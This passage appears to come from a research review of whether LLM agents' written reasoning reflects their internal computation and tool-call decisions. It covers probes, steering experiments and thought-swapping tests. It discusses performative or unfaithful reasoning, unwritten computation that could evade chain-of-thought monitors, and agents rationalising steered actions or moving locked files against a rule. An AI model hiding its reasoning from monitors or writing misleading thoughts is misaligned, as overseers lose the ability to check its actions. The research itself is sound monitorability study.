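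He and colleagues explain that filler dots give the model more positions at which to work in parallel but don't let it take more steps in sequence. Because the experimenter fixes the dots in advance, they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so they didn't help with the rearrangement puzzle. Dots also failed to replace the written reasoning in Mouseli and Moayedi's file-lock agent, even though a single pass can in principle count how often a lock has flipped.

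Whether a ReAct agent needs to write out its reasoning therefore depends largely on the decision. In the bridge example, recognising that the agent needs today's date doesn't seem to require a long series of steps. Working out where a file is after dozens of renames and moves could require one. An agent's log may contain similar-looking thoughts before both actions, even though the agent might need the written text only for the second.

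### Reasoning in vectors

A token passes on little of what the model has computed. One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state that produces it consists of thousands of numbers. Researchers have therefore built models that feed some of their internal state directly back into the network. In Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model's last hidden state becomes its next input, with no token in between. A looped transformer instead runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token.

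These designs remove the limit that forces long computations into the text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the opaque depth of a model like Coconut by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of vector steps. If the 64-layer model above took 1,000 such steps, its opaque depth would be about 5.2 million, over 300 times the highest figure for an open-weight model that reasons in text. Similarly, if an agent saved vectors to memory and read them back later, the depth would add up across the whole chain of memories, whereas notes saved as text don't increase it, however long the agent runs. A fixed number of vector steps still has a fixed depth, as He and colleagues point out, so such a model would also fail on long enough lists of swaps unless it could take more steps for longer lists.

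Reasoning entirely in vectors is still mostly a research method, and Sheffield and colleagues treat a switch to it by AI companies as hypothetical. Looping may already be in use, since *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Looping doesn't by itself make a model unusually deep, since running a block of 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. That would be a large increase by recent standards, but a model reasoning in vectors for thousands of steps could reach far greater depth.

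### When the answer forms

These limits don't tell us when a model that writes in words actually reaches its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find out with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At different points in a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, they estimated its final answer in three ways:

- A probe predicted the answer from the hidden states.
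- An inserted prompt forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and guessed which answer it was leading to.

If the first two methods can identify the answer and the third can't, the model has information about its answer that it hasn't yet written down. Boppana and colleagues call the text in such cases performative.

This happened often on MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall. The probes and forced answers were well above chance from the beginning of the reasoning, while the reader lagged behind. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over all points in the text, was 88%, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study. On one history question, the probe predicted an answer with high confidence before the model had finished reading the prompt, yet the model wrote that it needed to "recall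 the term" and then went through the options several times.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, so the written reasoning seems to have progressed along with the internal computation. The difference also depended on model size, with larger models reaching their MMLU answers earlier than smaller ones. Larger models may be able to recall some answers that smaller models have to work out in writing.

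The MMLU result is fairly convincing because the probes and forced answers agree, and the forced answers come from the model itself, so they can't be an artefact of training a probe. But a model that can give an answer early may still change it. On a question about Python syntax, one model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS) leaned towards option B until the 38th step, then wrote that it had realised something about Python 3 and moved sharply to C. Forcing an answer before that step would probably have produced the wrong one.

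The researchers also used the probe to stop the model once the probe was confident enough of the answer. The paper reports that this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 at a 95% confidence threshold, Goodfire reports that the model wrote 68% fewer tokens on MMLU while keeping 96.7% of its original accuracy, and 33% fewer on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. So even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, about a third of the text came after the answer was available, though most came before.

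Words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "aha", occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Responses in which the probe was highly confident contained half as many of these words as the less confident ones. However, individual uses did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. Kambhampati and colleagues were therefore right to warn against taking "aha" at face value, but a "wait" in a log is still a reasonable sign that the model was uncertain at some point in that response. It is weaker evidence that the model reconsidered at that word.

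Arithmetic gives a clearer case of models working out answers as they write. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested models on controlled multi-step problems in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. The models had not derived the answer when they finished reading the problem, and computed the intermediate answers while writing the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the text faithfully reflects the internal computation. The timing only partly supports this, because a model could compute each intermediate sum as it writes that step and still use a method the text doesn't describe, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

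Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models on a wider range of tasks, using seven benchmarks. At each reasoning step, they converted the model's hidden states into word probabilities to see whether it already favoured the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the model kept writing after the internal signal had stabilised.

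Agreement varied widely between tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, it was between 70% and 81% for all nine models, which is consistent with *Reasoning Theater*. On ProsQA, a planning task, it was at most 37%, and only 4% for one model. Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning text improved accuracy more. This suggests that reasoning text can help a model find the answer without accurately recording when the answer formed. But their measure of when the text reaches the answer is crude, because it looks for the first appearance of the right string, even if the model was only considering it as one possibility.

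### Many steps, few of them critical

Even when the reasoning as a whole matters, most individual steps may not. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each step influenced the model's final answer. Most steps had little causal effect, while a minority had a strong one. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that came after the internal answer had stabilised, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

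This seems to conflict with the results of removing all the written reasoning. He et al. replaced the finished reasoning of four open models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

Both results can be true because reasoning text is repetitive. If a model states an intermediate result in two sentences, deleting either one may change nothing, but deleting both could make the answer wrong. A test that changes one step at a time will then find that neither sentence has much effect. Long reasoning also contains abandoned attempts, restatements of the question and checks that find no error, and the answer may not depend on any of these.

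Another complication is that a step can be important for writing the rest of the text and then stop mattering. He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the finished reasoning, and accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points. This doesn't mean the order was irrelevant while the model was working. By the end, the answer was usually somewhere in the text, and the model only had to find the sentence containing it. When the researchers cut the reasoning of Qwen3-32B short on the AIME problems, accuracy closely followed how often the remaining part already stated the answer:

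| Share of reasoning kept | Correct answer already in the text (%) | Model answers correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| 75% | 68.3 | 60.0 |

On these problems, unlike the recall questions in *Reasoning Theater*, the model could rarely answer before the text contained the answer. The two studies are consistent if the need for text depends on both the model and the task. A model can recall a fact in one pass and then write about it at length. It can't solve a problem in one pass when the solution depends on results it doesn't yet have, although its written solution may still include steps it doesn't need.

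### Newer models need less text

Models have been able to solve a growing set of problems without written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked this, among other properties, for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student well over half an hour. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take such a student a few minutes.

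Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link the trend at OpenAI to improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Models that predict text better, measured as lower perplexity, also reason better without writing. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. draganover collected more evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that it holds consistently.

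A model can get better at unwritten reasoning without a much deeper network. Qwen3-32B couldn't combine four rotations in one pass, even though far smaller networks can learn to do more, so models had a lot of room to improve at a fixed depth. A better model may recognise a familiar type of problem, recall a useful result or find a way to do several steps in parallel. A problem that would take a student a long time may therefore take only a few sequential steps for a model that knows a shortcut.

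As a result, experiments on older models may overstate how much current agents depend on their written reasoning. A 2022 model may have needed to write down that a question required two searches, but a 2026 model might work that out as it processes the question and still write the same sentence.

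## Is the tool call decided before the thought is written?

Deciding whether to call a tool is often simple enough for a model to do in one forward pass, so an agent could decide before writing a thought. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue that reasoning models often do this. They could usually predict whether a model would call a tool from its hidden states before it had written any reasoning, and they could sometimes change its action by changing those states. Their study is some of the most direct evidence for the narration view because it concerns tool calls and not just answers to questions, though an action can be predictable before the model has settled on it.

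### Reading the call before the first word

The main experiments used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. When2Call, from NVIDIA, gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools can't help. A call is right in about 57% of cases. The second benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines simple requests that a listed function can handle with requests for which none of the listed functions is relevant.

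The researchers let each model respond normally and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position to predict this from the model's hidden states. The positions ran from the last token before the reasoning to the first token after it.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It fell once the model began to write, reached a low about 5% of the way through the text, and rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. The final prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly, and the prediction from before the text agreed with the final one over 80% of the time. Other studies also find similar early information. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that linear probes can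 predict the coming action at most layers, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for a related question, whether a tool is needed.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because thinking introduces uncertainty. It might also occur because the hidden state is measured at a different position. Just before the reasoning starts, the model has read the whole prompt and is at the same point in every example. When it is 5% of the way through, it is in the middle of a sentence, and much of the hidden state may concern the next word. The earlier information is still available through attention, so the dip is weak evidence that the model became less certain.

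The nearly perfect reading at the end is also unsurprising, since by then the text usually states what the model will do and the call is about to begin. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that probes can detect what a model is about to write without detecting its final answer. They had Qwen3.5-4B solve puzzles with several candidate answers, and trained probes on the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, however, its final answer was easier to read than the next option it would mention, even before it had mentioned any. The early readings in the tool-call study are largely free of interference from upcoming text, because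 the model is about to start its reasoning, not a call.

### Steering the call

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the action by using a steering vector v. They averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning, then subtracted the average for examples without a tool call from the average for examples with one. For each model and benchmark, they added αv at one layer in 100 examples where the model had not called a tool, and subtracted it in 100 where it had. The table shows how often the action changed at the highest strength α they tried.

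| Model | Benchmark | Strength (α) | Calls suppressed (%) | Calls induced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 58 | 79 |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It changed none of the actions in any setting, so the flips probably don't come from disturbing the model in general, though they tested only one unrelated direction. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered other models on yes-or-no questions and drew a new random control direction for each example. At high strengths, these random vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, as guessing would, but vectors built from the models' own answers flipped more.

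The tool-call study used very large steering strengths. The vector v is the difference between the average state before a call and the average state before no call, so α = 1 already moves one average to the other. Yet at α = 4, only 16% of Qwen's non-calls on When2Call became calls, and only 3% of GLM's. If the action depended only on this direction, a much smaller α should have been enough. Other parts of the network may have carried the original choice and counteracted the steering, or the choice may still have been open. GLM's results on When2Call also show that a signal can be easy to read but hard to steer. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9, but suppression changed only about 10% of actions at all three strengths.

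The steering vector seems to have flipped close decisions more easily than clear ones. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the unsteered model had written more reasoning, on average, for the examples that later flipped than for those that didn't, though the gap was tiny in one combination. When the researchers induced calls in Qwen on When2Call, the averages were 420 tokens for the examples that flipped and 158 for those that didn't.

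### "Play baby Shark"

In one example from When2Call, the user says "play baby Shark", and the only available function is set_volume. Qwen3-4B normally writes in its reasoning that it can't play music, then tells the user so. The early probe gives a call a probability of only 0.16. With the vector added at α = 12, the model again writes that the function only adjusts the volume. It then raises the possibility that the user wants the song played with this tool, writes that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and calls set_volume with that value.

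This thought is unfaithful because it presents a bad argument as the reason for a call that the researchers caused. But anyone who read the whole thought would have expected the model to set the volume to 100, so the vector may have changed the thought, and the thought may then have produced the call.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the unsteered ones and put each pair into one of six categories. The table adds up the flipped cases that both judges put in the same category, across both models and both benchmarks. (The sixth category, for pairs with no meaningful difference, had no flipped cases.)

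| How the steered response differed | Induced calls | Suppressed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Hedged or re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for a different action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models often rationalise the flip instead of resisting it. This describes the induced calls well, since 156 of 161 texts either made something up or dismissed an obstacle. But the choice of examples makes this hard to avoid. In many of them, the model had originally declined to call a tool because none fitted or a required detail was missing, so calling one anyway required ignoring the mismatch or inventing the detail.

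The suppressed calls look different, with the model hedging or wavering in 61 of 88 cases. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally made the call after a few sentences. Under steering, it wrote that the function might need a state as well as a city, produced almost three times as much text, and ended by asking the user for more information. This looks more like a model losing confidence as it writes than one justifying a decision it had already made. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have affected their labels. They disagreed on 7% to 38% of pairs, depending on the setting.

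Steering often lengthened the reasoning without changing the action. When a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model's reasoning was 3.6 times as long and went back and forth on whether the function accepted states or only cities, but the call was the same. In another case, a user wanted an application's name and version. The steered model first wrote that it needed a weather function, which wasn't on the list. It then went through the listed tools, found none suitable and declined, as it had without steering. The early state may have been strong enough to resist the steering, but rereading the list in its reasoning may also have helped the model return to its original decision.

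### The request or the decision?

The early probe reads the model's state just after it has processed the request and the tool list, which largely determine what a sensible model would do. If the user wants a song and the only tool is a volume control, the text alone is enough to predict that a good model won't call it. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that sees only the text. In their BFCL data, the requests that should and shouldn't lead to a call come from two different collections, so a probe could do well by telling the collections apart. On some When2Call examples, it could do well by detecting an empty tool list.

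In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a related question, which tool the model will call. For each tool, they took a few example requests and averaged the model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt to get a single vector. To predict the tool for a new request, they found the tool vector most similar to the new hidden state. They then did the same with BGE-small, a small encoder that turns a sentence into a single vector. The encoder was given only the request, without the tool list or the language model's hidden states.

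The table shows how often each method found the correct tool. MetaTool is a benchmark in which the model chooses among ten similar tools. The last column covers the 330 of 995 requests whose most similar tool description belonged to a wrong tool.

| Source of the vectors | BFCL (%) | MetaTool (%) | MetaTool, misleading descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76 | 72 | 47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69 | 43 | 31 |
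| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 77 | 50 |
| Encoder that sees only the request | 87 | 75 | 52 |

The encoder outperformed all three models' hidden states on BFCL, and only Llama's beat it on MetaTool, by two points. It was also slightly ahead when the descriptions were misleading, where the hidden states might be expected to have an advantage. So a probe can identify the right tool with fairly high accuracy without detecting anything about a decision.

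The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has had no instruction tuning, named the correct tool for only 3% of BFCL requests, yet Wu and colleagues could read the correct tool from its hidden states for 75% of them. The hidden states contained information about what the request was for, but the model almost never turned this into a correct call, so it would be odd to call this information the model's decision. The instruction-tuned version named the correct tool 92% of the time, while the readout found it only 74% of the time, so the readout also missed information that the model used.

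Researchers can detect the model's own choice only when it differs from what the request suggests, so one test uses wrong calls. Gemma chose a wrong tool on 274 MetaTool requests. Its hidden states predicted the same wrong tool in 156 of them, compared with 73 for the encoder and 106 for picking the tool with the closest description. Llama's hidden states predicted 104 of its 227 wrong calls, only slightly more than the 97 predicted by picking the closest description. Qwen's hidden states predicted 62 of 282, fewer than the encoder did.

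Another test presents the same request with the ten tools in a different order, which sometimes changes the model's answer. A method that ignores the order can't predict that change. When Gemma's answer changed, its hidden states matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen and 92 and 80 for Llama, and neither model passed the test the researchers had fixed in advance. Qwen did pass at one layer when they read its hidden states slightly later, after the prompt had begun the answer, but they tried this only after seeing the first results. This is good evidence that Gemma's hidden states contain something specific to its own answer, and weaker evidence for the other two models. Even in Gemma, the hidden states may reflect how the model interprets the request and the tool list, not a choice between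 tools.

Wu and colleagues also steered the choice of tool. They subtracted one tool's vector from another's and added the result once, at the last token of the prompt. This made eight models name the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs of tools, while random vectors did so in at most three pairs. The state just before a call can therefore influence which tool the model names. But the prompt had already opened the tool call, so the model wrote no thought between the edit and the tool's name. The experiment didn't test whether a thought would have changed the choice.

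*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides the missing text-only baseline for the choice between acting and doing nothing. In the study, Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

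When they also fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text. The method can therefore detect an early decision when there is one, which makes the reasoning model's low early score more informative. Mixing examples from different sources inflated the early signal, and the BFCL data might have the same problem.

These results don't refute the findings on tool calls. The timing analysis used only 196 short examples, and on full conversations the early states did carry some information beyond the text. Deciding whether to join a conversation is also subtler than deciding whether a volume control can play a song. An agent may well make the simpler kind of choice before it writes anything and work out the subtler kind as it writes.

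### Leaning, decision and commitment

Even if a probe beat every text-only baseline, that would not show that the thought had no effect on the tool call. Before the thought is written, the probability of an action is an average over all the thoughts the model might write, and a probe applied at that point estimates this average. The probability could be 0.95 because the model would almost certainly call the tool whatever it wrote, or because it has a 95% chance of writing a thought in favor of the call and acts on whatever thought it writes. The probe would score equally well in both cases, but we could ignore the thought only in the first.

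It therefore helps to separate three claims that "the model had already decided" can cover.

| Term | What is true before the thought | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | The hidden states favour one action | A probe predicts the action better than the text alone does |
| Decision | The model would take this action if it had to act now | Skip the thought and make the model act |
| Commitment | The model would take this action whatever plausible thought came next | Vary the thought and see whether the action stays the same |

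The probe results of Esakkiraja and colleagues are evidence of a leaning, subject to the doubts about the request. The early and late readings agree just over 80% of the time, so the early reading may have pointed to the wrong action in up to one case in five. Some of these will be probe errors. In others, the model may have changed course while writing, which would support the view that thoughts guide actions. The overall rate doesn't distinguish the two. It is also less impressive than it looks, because if the models mostly chose correctly on When2Call, always predicting a call would match the outcome about 57% of the time.

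Experiments by Cox and colleagues on question answering show that a model can lean clearly towards an answer, or even decide on one, before it writes its reasoning and still change it afterwards. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning with an AUROC of at least 0.988. The models were, on average, about as accurate without reasoning as with it, so they evidently didn't need it. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

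The inserted reasoning was deliberately misleading, so we can't infer that the models' own thoughts often overturn their early leanings. Still, a few sentences of text could change an answer that was almost perfectly predictable from the early signal. That signal was also much weaker on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.88.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which an answer becomes stable. They cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence, made them answer, and recorded their confidence. Typically, a single sentence caused most of the rise in confidence, and the answer hardly changed after that. This point, which they call the commitment boundary, came on average 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model, depending on the task, and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.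 Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave other answers with high confidence and later dropped them.

The researchers also altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary, and in 95% when they came after it. This suggests that the earlier text influenced the answer much more than the later text, although when the later numbers were altered, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led it to the answer.

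We can't tell from these figures how often a model has settled on its answer from the beginning, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. The easiest tool choices might be in that excluded group. But their method would work for tool calls. An experimenter could cut a thought short after each sentence, make the agent act, and see when its choice of action stops changing.

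### Separating the vector from the text

The steering results seem to be stronger evidence than the probes. But Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the thought and the action, so the vector may have changed the action by changing the thought.

A comparison within their own data suggests that the thought mattered. They also steered Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off, and the same vector at the same strength then had less effect:

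| Intervention on Qwen3-4B at α = 12 | With reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Induce calls, When2Call | 62 | 29 |
| Suppress calls, When2Call | 49 | 18 |
| Induce calls, BFCL | 53 | 27 |
| Suppress calls, BFCL | 26 | 20 |

Reasoning more than doubled the flip rate in two settings and nearly doubled it in a third. We would expect it to make little difference if the model had fixed its choice before the text and the text merely reported it. The steered model may have written arguments for the new action, which then made it more likely to choose that action. But a long thought also gives the vector many more positions at which to act, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

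Cox and colleagues also steered at every position after the prompt, including the words of the final answer. In some cases where steering flipped the answer, the reasoning stated true premises but the answer didn't follow from them. They take this as evidence that steering can bypass the text, which seems right. But they acknowledge that the steering may have acted directly on the choice of the final word. Stopping the steering before the answer would settle this, but they leave that experiment to future work. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

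The strongest control over whether a model calls a tool comes from an experiment in which the models did little reasoning. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built a similar vector and added it at every position. At α = −2, all five of their models stopped calling tools. At α = 2, four of them called a tool every time and the fifth did so 82% of the time. They measured each model's tendency by the probability that its first token would open a tool call. That measure doesn't suit a model that always begins with a thought, so they had to bypass the reasoning in models that reason first. Their results therefore show that a single direction can control calls made without a thought, but not how much control would remain if the model could think first.

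A better test would add the vector only while the model reads the prompt, then let it write its thought and action without further steering. If the actions still flipped, the early state would have a lasting influence. It could still exert that influence through the text, so the experimenter would also have to hold the text fixed, as Zaman and Srivastava did with their hints. For the Baby Shark request, this requires two new runs:

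- Give the unsteered model the steered thought, which ends by recommending a volume of 100. If it calls set_volume, the text was enough to produce the call.
- Give the model its original thought, which ends by declining, but steer its hidden states over the prompt. If it calls set_volume anyway, the early state can override the text.

An experimenter could test commitment without steering by sampling many thoughts from the same prompt. For requests where some thoughts recommend a call and others don't, the experimenter would check how closely the action follows the recommendation. The model would have written all of these thoughts itself, which avoids the artificial mistakes in Cox and colleagues' inserted reasoning. It would be best to start with requests where the early and late probes disagree. Suppose the model takes the action predicted by the early probe when made to act before writing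 anything, but takes the other action when allowed to finish its thought. Then it had a decision before the thought and changed it while writing.

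## Does changing the thought change the action?

Researchers can test whether an agent acts on its thoughts by changing the thoughts and seeing what the agent does next. Early tests on ReAct suggested that empty phrases worked about as well as real thoughts. In more recent tests, agents followed thoughts that contradicted their situation. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different pieces of text at different moments.

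### Changing the examples in a ReAct prompt

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, repeated the ALFWorld experiments of Yao and colleagues with newer models. (They had published a first version in 2024 as *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*.) As in the original, each prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of household task as the one the agent had to do. The researchers changed the thoughts in those examples in several ways:

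- To put the thoughts first, they gathered all of an example's thoughts at its start and reworded them so that they didn't give away where things were.
- For a placebo, they replaced each thought with text that had nothing to do with the task, such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step."
- To reorder the thoughts, they reversed the sequence of steps within each one.
- For an actions-only prompt, they deleted the thoughts.

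The table shows the percentage of games each model won. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games with each prompt, and the other two played 60.

| Model | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo | Reordered | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
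| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo won about three more games with the placebo than with ReAct. It should have won fewer if it had relied on the content of its thoughts. GPT-4-0613 won 42 of its 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success.

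Claude Opus doesn't fit that conclusion. It won 34 games with ReAct and 18 with the placebo, a gap too large to be chance. GPT-3.5-Instruct also did worse with the placebo, though by less. Many of the smaller differences in the table mean little, because even with the unchanged ReAct prompt, GPT-3.5-Instruct scored 44.7% in the 2024 version of the study and 50.7% in the later one.

The table also contains some evidence that thoughts can help. Both GPT-3.5 models won more games with all the thoughts at the start than with no thoughts, by 12 and 18 percentage points. A general plan at the start seems to have been more useful to these models than a comment before each step.

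GPT-4's result suggests that thoughts influence its actions rather than merely describing them, even though the influence here was harmful. If thoughts had no effect, deleting them should have left its score about the same. Instead, something about the thoughts, either those in the examples or those GPT-4 wrote itself, reduced its wins by more than half.

The choice of examples had the largest effect. When both examples showed a different type of task from the agent's own, every model won fewer than 7% of its games. Even replacing the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%. Putting the thoughts first helped little, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate with that ordering still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when the examples came from another task.

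Bhambri and colleagues infer that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning about the task. This is plausible, but the collapse doesn't show whether the thoughts had any influence. An agent would also fail if it learned the wrong kind of thought from its examples and then acted on it. Separating these explanations would require comparing how much mismatched examples reduce success with and without thoughts.

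Many of the agents' thoughts gave little guidance. A typical thought listed every place the agent might visit, which hardly narrowed the choice. After GPT-3.5-Instruct wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40% of the time.

These experiments all changed the examples that the model reads before the game starts. The models copied the format of their examples closely, so placebo examples would tend to produce placebo thoughts, but such examples also leave out the explanation of how the task divides into steps. In these runs, the researchers never changed a thought the agent had just written while leaving the rest of the context alone. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, before developers began training models to reason at length, and they took their writing style from the prompt.

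### Thinking before a file command

Mouseli and Moayedi did change the thought at the moment of action. In their file-lock task, the agent has at most eight turns to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and report.txt must be locked at the end. Each time the agent is told that a lock has flipped, it must work out the file's new status or use a turn to check it.

Qwen3-8B's violation rate (the share of its attempts to move or delete files that targeted locked ones) fell mainly because it wrote new thoughts rather than because it kept old ones. The same was true of Qwen3.5-9B, where new thoughts lowered the rate by 10.4 percentage points and keeping old ones lowered it by a further 1.4.

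The agents that reasoned did more work, so they were not avoiding locked files through inactivity. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B archived about 1.4 files per episode and completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes, compared with 0.8 files and 44% without it. The agent without reasoning checked locks almost twice as often, so it was not neglecting to check.

The model also had the facts it needed in most cases where it broke the rule. In 106 of its 112 violations involving log files, the history had explicitly described the file as locked, and its status had not changed since. When asked about files whose status hadn't changed, the model answered almost perfectly. The thought therefore did more than help the model keep track of the locks. It also seems to have connected what the model could already report with the rule about what it was allowed to do.

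The experiment with five kinds of thought block supports this. The table shows how many of the agent's attempts targeted locked files. The saved prompts come from later in the episodes, so these rates can't be compared with those for whole episodes.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Row of dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
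| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots made no real difference. The table of locks made Qwen3-8B readier to act. It issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and checked a lock only 18 times instead of 155. Surprisingly, the agent still didn't follow the rule reliably and moved many files that the table listed as locked.

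### Swapping thoughts between two histories

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the action follows the thought or the facts. They made pairs of histories that were identical except for one line. A log file started out locked in one history and unlocked in the other, and nothing later mentioned that file's lock. The model wrote a thought for each history, and the researchers then swapped the two thoughts and let the model write its next command.

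With its own thought, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the thought written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B broke the rule and moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. With that same thought, the models moved the file almost exactly as often when it really was unlocked, in 45 and 41 pairs respectively. Changing the history while keeping the thought fixed changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

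The history also shifted the probability of the move command in the expected direction, but by less than the thought did. The researchers left out prompts where the original agent had gone on to act on the file, so the result may not hold equally for those decisions.

A harder version flips the file's lock once, so its current status is the opposite of what the opening line states. Without a thought, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file more often than the unlocked one, in 17 of 122 pairs versus 4. With its own thought, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped the thoughts, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B's thoughts cut its moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 of 303, but it rarely moved the unlocked file either. Both of its thoughts usually led to some other command, so swapping them changed little and was not very informative.

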